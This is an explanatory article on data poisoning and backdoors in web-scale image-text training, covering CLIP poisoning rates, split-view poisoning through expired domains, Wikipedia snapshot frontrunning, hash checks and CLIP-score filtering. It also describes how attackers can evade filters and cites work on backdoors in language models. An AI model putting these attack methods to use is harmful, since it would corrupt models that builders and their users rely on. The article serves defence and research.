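# Defenses against data poisoning and backdoors in web-scale image-text training

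## How a few planted image-caption pairs can change a model

Data poisoning means planting examples in a model's training data so that the model learns something its builder did not intend. Image-text models are an easy target because their builders collect more pictures and captions from the open web than people could check by hand. The best-known is CLIP (Contrastive Language-Image Pre-training), which OpenAI published in 2021, and the name now also refers to the training method. CLIP models classify and search images and serve as parts of larger systems. Text-to-image diffusion models, which generate pictures from written prompts, are also trained on image-caption pairs.

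Radford, Kim and colleagues collected 400 million pairs for the original CLIP (*Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, 2021) by searching public sources for texts that contained any of 500,000 queries. Google's ALIGN, a similar model, used about a billion. The public collection LAION-2B, examined in *Parrot Captions Teach CLIP to Spot Text* (2023), holds 2 billion pairs filtered with OpenAI's CLIP, and the wider LAION-5B holds over 5 billion. Poisoning research uses much smaller datasets, usually Conceptual Captions (CC3M), with 3 million pairs, and a 15-million-pair subset of the Flickr collection YFCC. Some experiments use only a million pairs from either.

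### How CLIP learns from pairs

CLIP consists of an image encoder and a text encoder. Each turns its input into an embedding, a list of numbers, and both kinds of embedding have the same length, so that an image and a sentence become directly comparable. Training works on batches. From a batch of $N$ pairs one can form $N^2$ combinations of an image and a caption, of which only $N$ are real, and the encoders learn to give the real ones high similarity and the rest low similarity. In the notation of Yang, Gao and Mirzasoleiman (2024), in *Better Safe than Sorry*, the loss that training minimizes is

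$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{CLIP}} = -\frac{1}{2N}\sum_{j=1}^{N}\log\frac{\exp(\langle z_j^I, z_j^T\rangle/\tau)}{\sum_{k=1}^{N}\exp(\langle z_j^I, z_k^T\rangle/\tau)} \;-\; \frac{1}{2N}\sum_{k=1}^{N}\log\frac{\exp(\langle z_k^I, z_k^T\rangle/\tau)}{\sum_{j=1}^{N}\exp(\langle z_j^I, z_k^T\rangle/\tau)}$$

Here $z_j^I$ is the embedding of image $j$ and $z_j^T$ that of its caption, both scaled to length 1, so their inner product $\langle\cdot,\cdot\rangle$ equals their cosine similarity. The temperature $\tau$ is a positive number learned during training; the smaller it is, the more slight differences in similarity count. The left-hand sum measures, for each image, the share of its total similarity to all captions in the batch that falls on its own caption. The right-hand sum does the same for each caption across all images, which is why the loss is called symmetric. Radford and colleagues used batches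 of 32,768 pairs, so every image had one right caption and 32,767 wrong ones.

A trained CLIP model can classify images into categories for which it never had labels, which is called zero-shot classification. The user writes a caption for each class, such as "a photo of a dog", and the model picks the class whose caption embedding is closest to the image embedding. On ImageNet, a standard test with 1,000 classes, the best model of Radford and colleagues reached 76.2% accuracy without using any of ImageNet's 1.28 million labeled training images. Because the predicted class depends on where the image embedding lies relative to the caption embeddings, an attacker who can shift that position can change the prediction without access to the eventual classifier.

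### What an attacker may want

In targeted poisoning, the attacker wants the model to misread one particular image, for instance to classify a certain photograph of a deer as a truck. The attacker does not need to alter the photograph. A backdoor is a learned association that makes the model give the attacker's output for any image that carries a trigger, such as a small patch or a faint overlay. In attacks on the text encoder, the trigger can be a word or phrase.

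A poisoned pair is dirty-label if its caption does not fit the image, such as an image of a deer with a caption about trucks, and clean-label if the caption fits. The difference matters for defense because a filter can look for mismatches between images and captions.

Nearly all experiments use two measures, attack success rate (ASR) and clean accuracy (CA). *GARD* (Wang, Cai and colleagues, 2026) gives the usual definitions for backdoors. ASR is the percentage of triggered test images that the model assigns to the attacker's class, excluding images that already belong to that class. CA is the zero-shot accuracy on ordinary images, here on ImageNet. For targeted poisoning, ASR is the share of target images that the model misclassifies as the attacker intended. A defense should bring ASR close to zero and leave CA roughly unchanged.

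### Why a mismatched pair has such leverage

The loss has no term for whether a caption is true. It rewards the model for matching whatever pairs the dataset contains, and the correction it applies grows with the misfit. Let $p_{jk}$ be the share of image $j$'s similarity that falls on caption $k$, that is, the fraction inside the left-hand logarithm with caption $k$ in the numerator. Leaving aside the scaling to length 1 and the constant in front, one training step pushes the image embedding in the direction

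$$\frac{1}{\tau}\Big(z_j^T - \sum_{k=1}^{N} p_{jk}\, z_k^T\Big)$$

When the model already matches a pair well, $p_{jj}$ is close to 1, so the two terms nearly cancel and the pair barely changes the model. For a deer image with a truck caption, $p_{jj}$ is close to 0, so the push toward the truck caption is nearly at full strength. This push recurs each time the pair comes up, until the model learns to match the image with the caption. Well-matched pairs contribute little by comparison, even when there are many of them.

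Nothing else in the training data contradicts the attacker's pairs, because the target photograph or backdoor trigger appears only in them. A large encoder can learn the wrong caption for one photograph of a deer and still recognize other deer correctly. In a backdoor attack, the model learns to associate the trigger patch with the attacker's caption, whatever else the image shows. In *Poisoning and Backdooring Contrastive Learning*, Carlini and Terzis (2021) found that the embeddings of two unrelated images normally had a cosine similarity of about 0.1, which rose to 0.78 when both images contained the trigger.

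Two things work against the attacker. First, the model can fit a poisoned pair by moving the caption's embedding instead of the image's, which doesn't help the attacker. Attacks use more than one pair partly because attaching several different captions to the same image makes this harder. Second, clean pairs reinforce each other. Yang, Gao and Mirzasoleiman (2023), in *Robust Contrastive Language-Image Pre-training against Data Poisoning and Backdoor Attacks*, observe that thousands of cat pictures with cat captions update the model in much the same way, while a poisoned pair has no such reinforcement. The similarity between a poisoned image and its caption therefore rises more slowly early in training than it does for clean pairs.

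That head start does not last. In the same group's 2024 paper, with 0.01% of the data poisoned, the similarity scores of poisoned and clean pairs could not be told apart after one pass through the data. Attacks on supervised classifiers, by contrast, usually need several passes over the poison to work.

### How many pairs it took

Carlini and Terzis were the first to test such attacks on CLIP-style training. They trained models from scratch on CC3M and on the YFCC subset, for 30 passes each. For targeted poisoning, they trained 32 models and counted how often a model assigned the target image to a randomly chosen ImageNet class. Three poisoned pairs among 3 million, or 0.0001%, succeeded 40% of the time. For backdoors, they used a checkerboard patch covering less than 1% of the image, and 300 poisoned pairs, or 0.01%, gave an ASR of about 50%. Comparable clean-label attacks on supervised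 classifiers had needed around 1% of the training data. None of the poisoned models had significantly lower zero-shot accuracy, so checking CA alone would not have revealed the attacks.

Attacks begin to work at these rates but do not always succeed. The rates amount to very different numbers of pairs when applied to larger datasets.

| Training pairs | 0.0001% (targeted) | 0.01% (backdoor) | 300 pairs as a share |
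|---|---|---|---|
| 3 million (CC3M) | 3 | 300 | 0.01% |
| 400 million (OpenAI's CLIP) | 400 | 40,000 | 0.000075% |
| 5 billion (scale of LAION-5B) | 5,000 | 500,000 | 0.000006% |

If a backdoor requires poisoning a certain share of the dataset, an attacker has to plant half a million pairs among 5 billion, which calls for something like buying up expired domains whose images are still indexed. If it requires only a certain number of pairs, a few hundred might be enough, and a person with an ordinary website could supply them.

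### Does the number matter, or the share?

Carlini and Terzis tested how dataset size affects backdoors in image-text models by varying the size while keeping the number of poisoned pairs fixed. With 300 poisoned pairs, the backdoor was equally strong at 50,000 training pairs and at 3 million. With 75, it kept its strength up to about a million pairs and weakened at 2 and 3 million. To save computing time, they measured strength by how closely the embeddings of triggered images cluster, not by attack success rate. Larger models were also easier to backdoor: a model with 1 million parameters never learned the backdoor, one with 5 million sometimes did, and one with 30 million always did.

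*ToxicTextCLIP* (2025), which attacks the text side, reports similar counts. With 50 to 75 poisoned pairs among a million from CC3M, a trigger in a search query brought up images of the attacker's class, with a hit rate above 80% in the top five results.

The results for targeted poisoning fit the idea less well. On the YFCC subset, 15 poisoned pairs among 15 million succeeded only 20% of the time, half the rate of three pairs on CC3M. Carlini and Terzis interpret this as showing that the larger dataset is not much harder to poison. But the success rate was lower even with five times as many poisoned pairs. Dilution by the additional clean pairs may be part of the reason, though the datasets differ in more than size.

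The most thorough test of how few poisoned examples can change a model used language models. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained models of 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch. They scaled the amount of training text to each model's size and also trained the two smaller models on half and double that amount, so the runs ranged from 6 billion to 260 billion tokens (word fragments). To this text they added 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents meant to make the model produce gibberish after a trigger phrase. With three random seeds per setting, they trained 72 models in total. A hundred documents did not work. With 250, every model acquired the backdoor, although these documents made up 0.0035% of the tokens for the smallest model and 0.00016% for the largest.

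Later experiments on language models support the same conclusion, but with different thresholds. *SilentCall* (2026) fine-tuned a 4-billion-parameter model 161 times with varying amounts of clean and poisoned data. No backdoor took hold with fewer than 750 poisoned examples, even when they made up 49% of the data, but backdoors became common from about 1,000. The figure of 250 evidently applies only to one simple behavior and one kind of training. Souly and colleagues left open whether their backdoors would survive the further training that turns a raw model into an assistant. Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, have since found that pretraining backdoors can survive such training on clean data, and that they grow stronger with model size.

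In *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning* (September 2026), Halder, Dey and Pehlevan study how much worse a language model becomes on ordinary text when a share $\varepsilon$ of its training data is poisoned. In their training runs, the loss of quality roughly followed a power law, $\Delta \approx C\varepsilon^a$, with a non-integer exponent $a$. To explain this, they solve a simplified regression problem in which rare, extreme examples carry part of the useful signal and the learner clips extreme values at the best threshold. A parameter $q$ describes how quickly examples become rarer as they become more extreme.

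The exponent depends on how much data there is per dimension of the model. When data and dimension grow in proportion, the damage scales as $\varepsilon^{q/(q+2)}$. When data is plentiful, it scales as $\varepsilon^{2-2/q}$. For $q=2$, these exponents are 1/2 and 1, so cutting the poisoned share to a hundredth reduces the damage to a tenth in the first case and to a hundredth in the second. A single poisoned example can outweigh the clean ones if only a handful of them bear on a given dimension, but its effect averages out if there are many.

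This result is consistent with the near-constant number because Halder and colleagues measure general quality, not the success of a backdoor. Together, the two results imply that if the number of poisoned documents stays fixed while the clean data grows, $\varepsilon$ falls and so does the harm to ordinary performance, but the backdoor remains. The theory's exact results hold only for the simplified problem, its link to real language models rests on further assumptions, and the law may not extend to arbitrarily small shares.

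Both the near-constant number and the theory concern language models, which learn to predict the next token. CLIP learns by comparing the pairs within a batch, so the effect of a poisoned pair depends partly on what else is in the batch. OpenAI also trained CLIP for 32 passes over its data, while language-model pretraining often makes about one. The image-text curve of Carlini and Terzis stops at 3 million pairs, less than a hundredth of what OpenAI used. It is therefore unknown whether 300 pairs would backdoor a model trained on 400 million pairs, or on 5 billion. A builder would still be unwise to rely on clean data to dilute the poison, since experiments with a fixed number of backdoor poisons mostly suggest that it doesn't.

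### What the defender has to work with

Many defenses for ordinary image classifiers sort the training images by label and look for a group within a class that does not belong. A web-scale image-text dataset has captions instead of class labels, and these are often vague or wrong even when nobody has tampered with them. There is also no clean copy of the data to compare with. People cannot review hundreds of millions of pairs, and doing so would remove the advantage of using unlabeled web data. Builders already clean the data automatically, for example by removing duplicates, but this cleaning targets noise rather than deliberate attacks.

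Full-scale training also takes too much computing to repeat on a suspicion of poisoning, so a builder gets only one run. Radford and colleagues trained one of their largest models on 256 graphics processors (GPUs) for 12 days and another on 592 for 18 days. The shorter run took about 74,000 GPU-hours, compared with roughly 100 for each model that Carlini and Terzis trained on CC3M. The smaller scale let Carlini and Terzis train 32 models to measure how often an attack worked.

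Most CLIP users download a checkpoint, the saved weights of a model that someone else trained, instead of training the model themselves. This gives attackers another route. *BadCLIP++* (2026) describes both routes. An attacker can just plant pairs in public data and wait for someone to train on them, or can train a model with a backdoor and publish it for others to download.

Research on safer pretraining usually assumes that the attacker can only plant data. In the two papers by Yang, Gao and Mirzasoleiman, the attacker has full knowledge of the model and the training procedure but cannot alter training, and can poison at most 1% of the data in the 2023 paper and 0.15% in the 2024 one. *Pre-training CLIP against Data Poisoning with Optimal Transport-based Matching and Alignment* (2025) adopts the same limits on access and contrasts them with studies in which the attacker modifies training.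 An attacker who controls training can do much more, such as fitting the trigger and the model to each other, as optimized-trigger attacks like BadCLIP do. Filtering the data doesn't help in this case, because the victim never handles it. Wang and colleagues therefore assume a defender who has the suspect model and a small set of clean pairs, but doesn't know the trigger or the attacker's target class.

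What a defender can do depends on which of these situations applies:

| Point of action | What the defender does | What it requires | Of use against a malicious checkpoint? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Download | Check that each image is still the one in the index | A trustworthy record of the original images | No |
| Filtering | Drop pairs that fit badly or stand out | A way to score pairs that the poison has not corrupted | No |
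| Training | Change the procedure so that poisoned pairs do not sink in | Control of the training run | No |
| Finished model | Look for a backdoor, or remove it by further training | The weights, and usually some trusted data | Yes |
| Use | Screen incoming images for triggers | Access to the inputs | Yes |

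## Making sure the downloaded images are the ones that were indexed

The largest public image-text datasets are published as an index, a table that lists each image's caption and web address. Anyone who wants to train on the data has to download the images from the original websites. Copyright and privacy are part of the reason, and so is size. For CommonPool, a collection of 12.8 billion image-text pairs made for the data-selection competition DataComp, the index takes up 3 terabytes and the images take up 450 terabytes. Downloading the 5.8 billion images of LAION-5B with img2dataset, the most widely used program for this, took seven days on ten machines.

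Months or years can pass between indexing and download. In the meantime, whoever controls an image's web address can replace the image, while the caption in the index stays the same. In *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) worked out how an attacker could exploit this delay. They call the attack split-view poisoning because the dataset's maker and the person who downloads it see different versions of the same item.

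### Split-view poisoning

The simplest version relies on expired domains. Website owners lease their domain names, and when an owner stops paying, anyone else can register the name. The attack then takes four steps:

1. The maker of a dataset finds an image and caption on a website and adds the image's address to the index.
2. The website's owner lets the domain lapse, but the index still lists the address.
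3. An attacker, who can read the public index, registers the domain.
4. A builder downloads the dataset. The attacker's server returns a different image, and the builder's software stores it with the old caption.

The attacker doesn't need to know when anyone will download the dataset, because every download after step 3 includes the new image. The attacker can't change the captions, but the attack can still work. Carlini and colleagues tested this by replacing images in their own copy of LAION-400M and training a CLIP model on it. They substituted each of ten photographs for 1,000 images whose captions mentioned a wrong class, replacing only images from domains that were for sale. The model assigned six of the ten photographs to the wrong class. They also tried to make ten other photographs trigger the safety filter of the image generator Stable Diffusion, and nine did.

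A thousand images are 0.00025% of LAION-400M, which is more than 100 times the size of CC3M. All the swaps went into a single training run, so the success rates come from one model, and they are for targeted poisoning, not backdoors.

### What it would cost

Carlini and colleagues looked up every domain in ten datasets in May and August 2022. Seven of these were image-text datasets and three were older collections of faces. They counted a domain as expired if it no longer existed in any of four lookups, and then checked which expired domains were for sale. Six of the ten give an idea of the range:

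| Dataset | Released | Images (millions) | On expired domains | Within reach for $1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LAION-2B-en | 2022 | 2,323 | 0.29% | at least 0.01% |
| COYO-700M | 2022 | 747 | 1.51% | at least 0.10% |
| LAION-400M | 2021 | 408 | 0.71% | at least 0.05% |
| Conceptual 12M | 2021 | 12 | 1.19% | at least 0.12% |
| CC3M | 2018 | 3.3 | 1.04% | at least 0.08% |
| PubFig (faces) | 2010 | 0.06 | 6.48% | at least 0.32% |

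At 2023 prices, controlling 0.01% of either LAION-400M or COYO-700M would have cost about $60 a year. That share is about 41,000 images in LAION-400M and 75,000 in COYO-700M, far more than the thousand per target in the training experiment.

A new dataset is not safe either. Carlini and colleagues checked COYO-700M on the day it was released, August 30, 2022, and found that 0.1% of its images were already on expired domains that together cost less than $1,000. Collecting the dataset had taken nearly a year, long enough for some of the websites indexed earliest to disappear.

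Swapped images only affect people who download the dataset afterwards, so the researchers also measured how often people do. They registered six lapsed domains per dataset, answered every request with a "not found" error and logged the traffic. Counting only visitors who requested at least 90% of the listed images on those domains, they found more than 800 downloads in six months. CC3M, by then four years old, was downloaded at least 29 times a month.

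They found no sign that anyone had carried out the attack. In CC3M, one domain had changed hands and returned different images, but its new owner was a domain speculator showing advertisements. For LAION-400M, they could compare the current images only with embeddings of the originals. By that measure, 175 million images had changed within five months of release and 183 million within nine. Since the number hardly grew in the last four months, much of the difference may come from how the images were processed rather than from changes on the websites. They inspected a few thousand of the affected domains, and none looked malicious.

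### Checking hashes at download

The direct defense is a cryptographic hash, a short string computed from a file. Changing a single bit of the file gives a completely different string, and with a sound hash function such as SHA-256 nobody can feasibly construct a second file with the same one. When the makers of a dataset collect image $x_i$, they compute $h_i = H(x_i)$ and publish it in the index next to the address and caption. The downloading program later receives some file $x_i'$ from that address and keeps it only if

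$$H(x_i') = h_i$$

An attacker who buys the domain can then serve the original image or make the builder lose the pair, but can't get a poisoned image into the dataset.

Harmless changes also fail the hash check. Websites re-encode, crop and resize their pictures or replace them with sharper versions. Carlini and colleagues had a copy of CC3M from 2018 and downloaded the same addresses again in 2023. Of 3.3 million images, 2.9 million were still online, but only 1.1 million matched their original hashes. The check would have discarded 1.8 million images, or 62% of those still available, and left a third of the original dataset. An attacker with 0.01% of CC3M would control 330 images, so the builder would lose more than 5,000 other images for each poisoned one. A builder who downloads soon after indexing should lose fewer.

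Unlike a cryptographic hash, a perceptual hash can still match an image after someone has compressed it or converted it to another format (Cole, *Similarity at scale*, 2026). COYO-700M came with perceptual hashes, and checking them would save many of the images that a cryptographic check rejects. But an attacker can adjust a poisoned image until its perceptual hash matches the original's, so Carlini and colleagues concluded that perceptual hashes would not meaningfully prevent the attack. For now, a builder has to choose between a perceptual check, which an informed attacker can get around, and a cryptographic check, which may reject most of an old dataset.

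### Hashes in practice since 2023

Before the study by Carlini and colleagues, only the face datasets FaceScrub and PubFig had cryptographic hashes of their images. For each dataset, only one of the six most popular download scripts checked the hashes. LAION-5B included hashes of each image's address and caption, but these hashes stay the same when the image changes. After the researchers contacted the maintainers, six datasets added image hashes: CC3M, Conceptual 12M, LAION-400M and the three parts of LAION-5B. The researchers also added a verification option to img2dataset, which had accounted for about three quarters of the requests to their domains.

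Img2dataset computes a SHA-256 hash of every image it downloads, but by default it does not compare that hash with a published one. Its documentation suggests the check to users who want to be "extra safe" and warns that some of the rejected images are still good. CommonPool's index also contains a hash for every image, as Hong, Hutson and colleagues describe in *A Common Pool of Privacy Problems* (2025), but DataComp's download instructions do not mention checking it. By the time that paper appeared, people had downloaded DataComp's datasets 2.2 million times. Carlini and colleagues say people are reluctant to check hashes because they would lose data, and "many people prefer a high accuracy model to a secure one". Three web-scale datasets that appeared after Carlini and colleagues' paper, MMC4, RefinedWeb and OBELISC, had no hashes.

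LAION later also used its hashes to remove links to suspected child sexual abuse images. It withdrew LAION-5B in December 2023 because a Stanford researcher had found such links in the dataset. LAION (2024) then compared its stored hashes with lists from child-protection organizations and removed 2,236 links without opening any of them. The cleaned dataset, Re-LAION-5B, has 5.5 billion pairs.

*AI Data Security* (2025), guidance that the US National Security Agency wrote with the FBI and agencies from four countries, recommends that dataset makers attach a hash to every item and that model builders discard any item that doesn't match its hash. It also asks dataset makers to download their own data again periodically and to remove or review any item that has changed. *VisoGender* (2023), a small benchmark of hand-picked images, promised such checks every six months. For a dataset of billions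 of images, each check would require downloading the whole dataset again. A website can also defeat the check by showing the original image to the inspector and a different one to everyone else.

Hash checks assume that no one has tampered with the index, because anyone who can alter it can replace an image's hash along with its address. *Poisoned Acoustics* (2026), a study of poisoned audio data, proposes combining the hashes of all items in a Merkle tree, which yields one short value for the whole dataset. The dataset's maker signs that value, so that any later change to an item or its hash can be detected.

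### Randomized and delayed snapshots

Some datasets are snapshots of websites that keep changing. Wikipedia, which supplies text for language models and images for some image-text datasets, publishes a snapshot twice a month. In what Carlini and colleagues call frontrunning, an attacker edits a page shortly before the snapshot program reaches it. Moderators may undo the edit within the hour, but it stays in the snapshot permanently. The program copied articles in a fixed order, so an attacker could usually predict to within about half an hour when it would reach a given article. Ignoring blocks and limits on editing, the researchers estimated from past edits and reversals that an attacker could get malicious edits to 6.5% of English articles into a snapshot. They made no edits themselves.

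Hashes don't help when the snapshot already contains a malicious edit, because the snapshot itself is the original. The defense is to require an edit to survive longer before it enters the final copy. If moderators need a time $\Delta$ to undo a bad edit, they can catch it only if it was made more than $\Delta$ before the final copy.

One way to do this is to copy the articles in random order over a longer period. Carlini and colleagues put the average $\Delta$ for English Wikipedia at 2.5 hours. If the copying is spread evenly over 24 hours, the chance that a given article is copied during those 2.5 hours is $2.5/24$, so if an attacker edits each article once, about 90% of the articles are copied without the edit. The protection is weaker if the attacker uses several accounts to restore the edit after each reversal.

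The other way is to hold the snapshot back and apply corrections that trusted moderators make in the meantime. Extending the review time from five minutes to a day would raise the share of vandalism caught from 50% to 90%. Both methods work less well for seldom-visited articles and for languages with few moderators, and neither stops an edit that looks legitimate to a human reader. Carlini and colleagues told Wikipedia about the problem before publication. Two years later, the NSA recommended the same two defenses and still said the snapshots were taken at known times.

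### Dead links and later audits

The images behind an index gradually disappear even without an attacker, so two builders who use the same index in different years train on different data. *Towards More Realistic Membership Inference Attacks on Large Diffusion Models* (2023) reports that about 10% of the LAION-5B links no longer worked. For *Embedding Geometries of Contrastive Language-Image Pre-Training* (2024), fewer than 90% of DataComp's images were available, and the CLIP models trained on them came close to the reference results but did not match them.

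Some downloaders replace images that fail to download with other images. *Theia* (2026) describes one, used for a dataset of disaster photographs, that draws a new address after each failure until it has exactly 100,000 images. It also rejects incomplete files and error pages saved as pictures. These checks catch broken files, but they would accept a complete image that differs from the one indexed.

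Link rot also makes it harder to investigate a poisoned model. An auditor who opens the links later may not see the images the model was trained on, because an attacker may have restored the originals or let the domain lapse again. The reliable evidence is the builder's own copy of the data, or at least the hashes that img2dataset stores by default. A builder can compare these hashes with the published ones even after training, but only if both are the same type. LAION describes its hashes as MD5 and SHA-1, while img2dataset stores SHA-256 unless configured otherwise.

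Distributing the images themselves would remove dead links and the opportunity for split-view poisoning. *Public Domain 12M* (2024) does this with copyright-free images, and *Between Randomness and Arbitrariness* (2024) does so with openly licensed ones. Datasets built this way are smaller, though, and Public Domain 12M has about a thousandth as many images as CommonPool.

### Poison that was there before indexing

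A matching hash shows only that an image hasn't changed since someone computed the hash. If an attacker posts a poisoned image on an ordinary website and a dataset maker then collects it, the hash will match at every later download. This attacker can't be sure that the page will end up in a dataset, but also writes the caption, which is impossible in split-view poisoning.

A hash may also have been computed long after its entry was collected. CommonPool's addresses and captions come from web crawls made between 2014 and 2022, and its images were downloaded only afterwards. If a domain changed owners in between, the new owner's image received a valid hash. LAION assembled LAION-5B in the summer of 2022 and computed the image hashes in March 2023, so the same could have happened there unless it worked from stored copies. Nobody had kept the original files for LAION-400M, so hashes added later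 can only verify that an image matches a later download.

Builders who crawl the web themselves have no earlier version to compare with. The NSA suggests accepting an image-caption pair only if it appears on many websites, so that an attacker would have to plant it on many of them. This rule would also exclude every photograph that appears on only one site. To keep such pictures, a builder has to judge each pair by its content.

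## Filtering pairs by how well image and caption match

Makers of large image-text datasets already check the content of every pair to get better models. Most captions on the web are alt text, which website owners attach to images for blind users and search engines, and much of it describes the image badly. *Who's in and who's out?* (Hong, Kohno and colleagues, 2024) cites a survey of a million popular websites in which 11% of the home-page images with alt text had uninformative text, such as the word "blank". Filters that remove such pairs also remove some poisoned pairs.

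### What large datasets go through

Gadre, Ilharco and colleagues (2023) describe in *DataComp* how they built CommonPool. They extracted about 88 billion distinct pairs of image URL and alt text from web crawls, tried to download 40 billion of the images and obtained 16.8 billion. Removing unsafe material left 13.6 billion pairs, and then removing near-copies of test images left 13.1 billion. CommonPool is a random sample of 12.8 billion of these.

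Choosing a training set from the pool usually starts with simple rules. The basic ones in DataComp require an English caption of more than two words and five characters, and an image that is neither tiny nor very elongated. About 23% of pairs pass. The next step is the CLIP score, the cosine similarity between the embeddings of an image and its caption according to an existing CLIP model. A pair stays if

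$$\langle z^I, z^T\rangle \ge \theta$$

LAION set the threshold $\theta$ at 0.3 for LAION-400M and at 0.28 for the English part of LAION-5B. LAION-5B kept about a tenth of its 50 billion candidate pairs. Gadre and colleagues took the 30% of CommonPool with the highest scores and kept only the English pairs whose images resembled those in ImageNet. This left 1.4 billion pairs, or 11% of the pool, which became DataComp-1B. A model trained on DataComp-1B reached 79.2% zero-shot accuracy on ImageNet, compared with 72.3% for one trained on the unfiltered pool with the same amount of compute. Unlike hash checks, this filtering is therefore useful even to dataset builders who don't consider poisoning.

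*TraceGuard* (Li, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) surveys newer filters, which use models trained to recognize good pairs or compare the web caption with a machine-written one. Some filters from 2025 combine several quality scores or learn which pairs to keep based on how well models trained on them perform. Builders of text-to-image models often replace the captions. *On the Feasibility of Poisoning Text-to-Image AI Models via Adversarial Mislabeling* (Wu, Bhaskar and colleagues, 2025) examined 13 such models released between 2022 and 2024. All eight documented models from OpenAI's DALL-E 3 onward were trained on captions written by a vision-language model (VLM), which takes an image and produces text about it.

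Researchers developed these steps to improve data quality, and they have tested only some of them against poison:

| Step | Poison it should remove | What tests have measured |
|---|---|---|
| Language, length and size rules | Hardly any | Data quality |
| Removing duplicates | Repeated copies of one image | Data quality; poison in a retrieval database |
| CLIP-score threshold | Pairs with false captions | Data quality and poison |
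| Scoring mirrored images | False captions that are also printed in the image | Data quality |
| Learned filters | Pairs with false captions | Mostly data quality, sometimes poison |
| Machine-written captions | False captions | Data quality; attacks on the captioning model |

An attacker can pass the simple rules by pairing an ordinary photograph with a plain English caption. The rules can also raise the share of poisoned pairs in the dataset. If all the poisoned pairs pass and only 23% of the others do, that share more than quadruples, and if only 11% do, as in DataComp-1B, it rises ninefold. This helps the attacker only if the attack's success depends on the share of poisoned pairs rather than their number, which is an open question for CLIP.

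### What a CLIP-score threshold catches

Suppose a filter removes pairs that score below 0.28, and a photograph of a dog scores 0.31 with the caption "a dog on a lawn" and 0.14 with "a truck on a road". If an attacker plants the photograph with the truck caption, the filter removes the pair. But the attacker could instead add a small patch to photographs of trucks and caption them "a truck on a road". These captions are accurate, so the pairs score about 0.3 and pass the filter. If the patch appears only with truck captions, the model may learn to treat it as a sign of a truck. This attack is harder to carry out because the model can match each image to its caption by the truck alone and gains little from learning the patch.

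In *Data Poisoning Attacks Against Multimodal Encoders*, Yang, He and colleagues (2022) tested such a filter on data for fine-tuning, the further training of an existing CLIP model. They planted 125 airplane images with captions about sheep, making up 0.08% of a dataset drawn from two small research collections. In the poisoned model, 94% of new sheep captions retrieved an airplane among the first ten images. They then scored the pairs with a second, clean CLIP model. Clean pairs had a cosine distance (1 minus the CLIP score) of around 0.75 and poisoned pairs of around 0.85, so they dropped everything above 0.80. When they fine-tuned on the remaining pairs, 1.6% of sheep captions retrieved an airplane, compared with 20% for a model trained on clean data. Ordinary searches worked about as well as before.

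Yang and colleagues could place the threshold between the two groups because they knew which pairs were poisoned. They suggest that builders who don't know this label a random sample by hand. But at a poisoning rate of 0.08%, a sample of 1,000 pairs contains less than one poisoned pair on average, and at 0.0001%, builders would have to label about a million pairs to find one. They can use the sample to estimate how many good pairs a threshold would discard, but hardly how much poison it would catch. Builders also can't copy a threshold from someone else, because scores differ between models. The cutoff for the top 30% of CommonPool is 0.281 with one of OpenAI's CLIP models and 0.243 with another.

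Li and colleagues ran the broadest test of CLIP-score filtering against poison, with 19 attacks on several kinds of image-text model. On average, the filter removed 37% of the poisoned pairs and 4.6% of the clean ones. The average hides a sharp division. The filter caught 97% of the pairs in the patch backdoor of Carlini and Terzis and nearly all of those in the attack by Yang and colleagues, both of which use false captions. It caught none in *Shadowcast* (2024), an attack on VLMs whose captions match what the images show. For five attacks on CLIP-style models, the results before and after training were:

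| Attack | Poisoned pairs removed | Fall in attack success (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Targeted poisoning with false captions | 100% | 100 |
| ToxicTextCLIP | 94% | 46 |
| BadCLIP++ | 26% | 5 |
| Text-guided backdoor | 9% | 48 |
| C² Attack, which manipulates concepts | 1% | 2 |

ToxicTextCLIP shows that an attack can succeed even if only a little poison gets past the filter. In a separate test, Li and colleagues removed only the poisoned pairs that their own filter had found, about nine in ten, and the attack still succeeded 79% of the time. When they removed every poisoned pair, it succeeded less than 2% of the time. The text-guided backdoor weakened although most of its poison remained, but the model's ordinary performance also fell by 14 points, so the filtering may simply have made the model worse. Most of the CLIP experiments used only 100,000 pairs.

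VDC, which uses a VLM to look for contradictions between image and text, did somewhat better in the same comparison. It removed 47% of the poisoned pairs but also 23% of the clean ones. It too missed every poisoned pair in one of the attacks with plausible captions.

LAION and DataComp filter much more strictly than Li and colleagues did. If poisoned pairs score like clean ones, keeping the top 30% removes 70% of both, so the poisoning rate stays the same. The attacker would have to plant about three times as many pairs to get the same number into the training set. But OpenAI's CLIP models are public, so an attacker can compute the scores in advance and plant only pairs that will pass.

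### Whose data a strict threshold removes

A stricter threshold removes some kinds of clean data more than others. Hong and colleagues compared CommonPool before and after CLIP filtering, inferring automatically whom the pairs were about. The filter was more likely to exclude pairs about LGBTQ+ people, older women and younger men, and more likely to keep pairs about Western countries than about other countries. Some groups that were already rare in the pool lost a larger share of their pairs than common groups did. Images from stock-photo sites and American and British news sites passed at much higher rates than average.

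Hong and colleagues note that OpenAI's documentation for CLIP excludes deployed uses, yet datasets filtered with CLIP have been used to train image generators with tens of millions of users. They measured whose images the filter removes, but not how the trained models then treat those people. Still, a builder who raises the threshold to remove more poisoned pairs should expect to lose more pictures of people who are already scarce in the data, and should check the losses by group as well as in total.

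### How a bad pair can get a high score

The filter depends on a scoring model that was trained on web data. OpenAI has never released the training data of the CLIP models that LAION and DataComp used. If a scoring model contains the attacker's backdoor, it will give a high score to triggered images paired with the attacker's caption, and the filter will keep the pairs it should remove. An attacker can also alter an image slightly so that its embedding moves toward a false caption. A more capable scoring model is not necessarily a better filter. *The Devil is in the Details* (Yu, Tian and colleagues, 2023) tried a much stronger CLIP model and got no better training data. A second model from a different source might still help against poison, because the attacker would have to fool both. Builders without a model they trust can use one trained on the suspect data to look for outliers, but this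 requires other methods.

Printing text on an image is a simpler way to raise its score. CLIP recognizes printed words, so a picture of a dog matches a caption about trucks better if the word "truck" is printed on it. Yu and colleagues tried finding the text in images and covering it before scoring, but this did not work well. Mirroring worked better. OpenAI trained its CLIP models without mirrored images, so they are bad at reading mirrored text but still recognize mirrored objects. Yu and colleagues therefore scored the mirror image of every picture and dropped pairs that scored below 0.19. Together with a second matching model, this reduced 96 million pairs to 54 million, and average performance across 38 tests rose from 27.4% to 32.2%.

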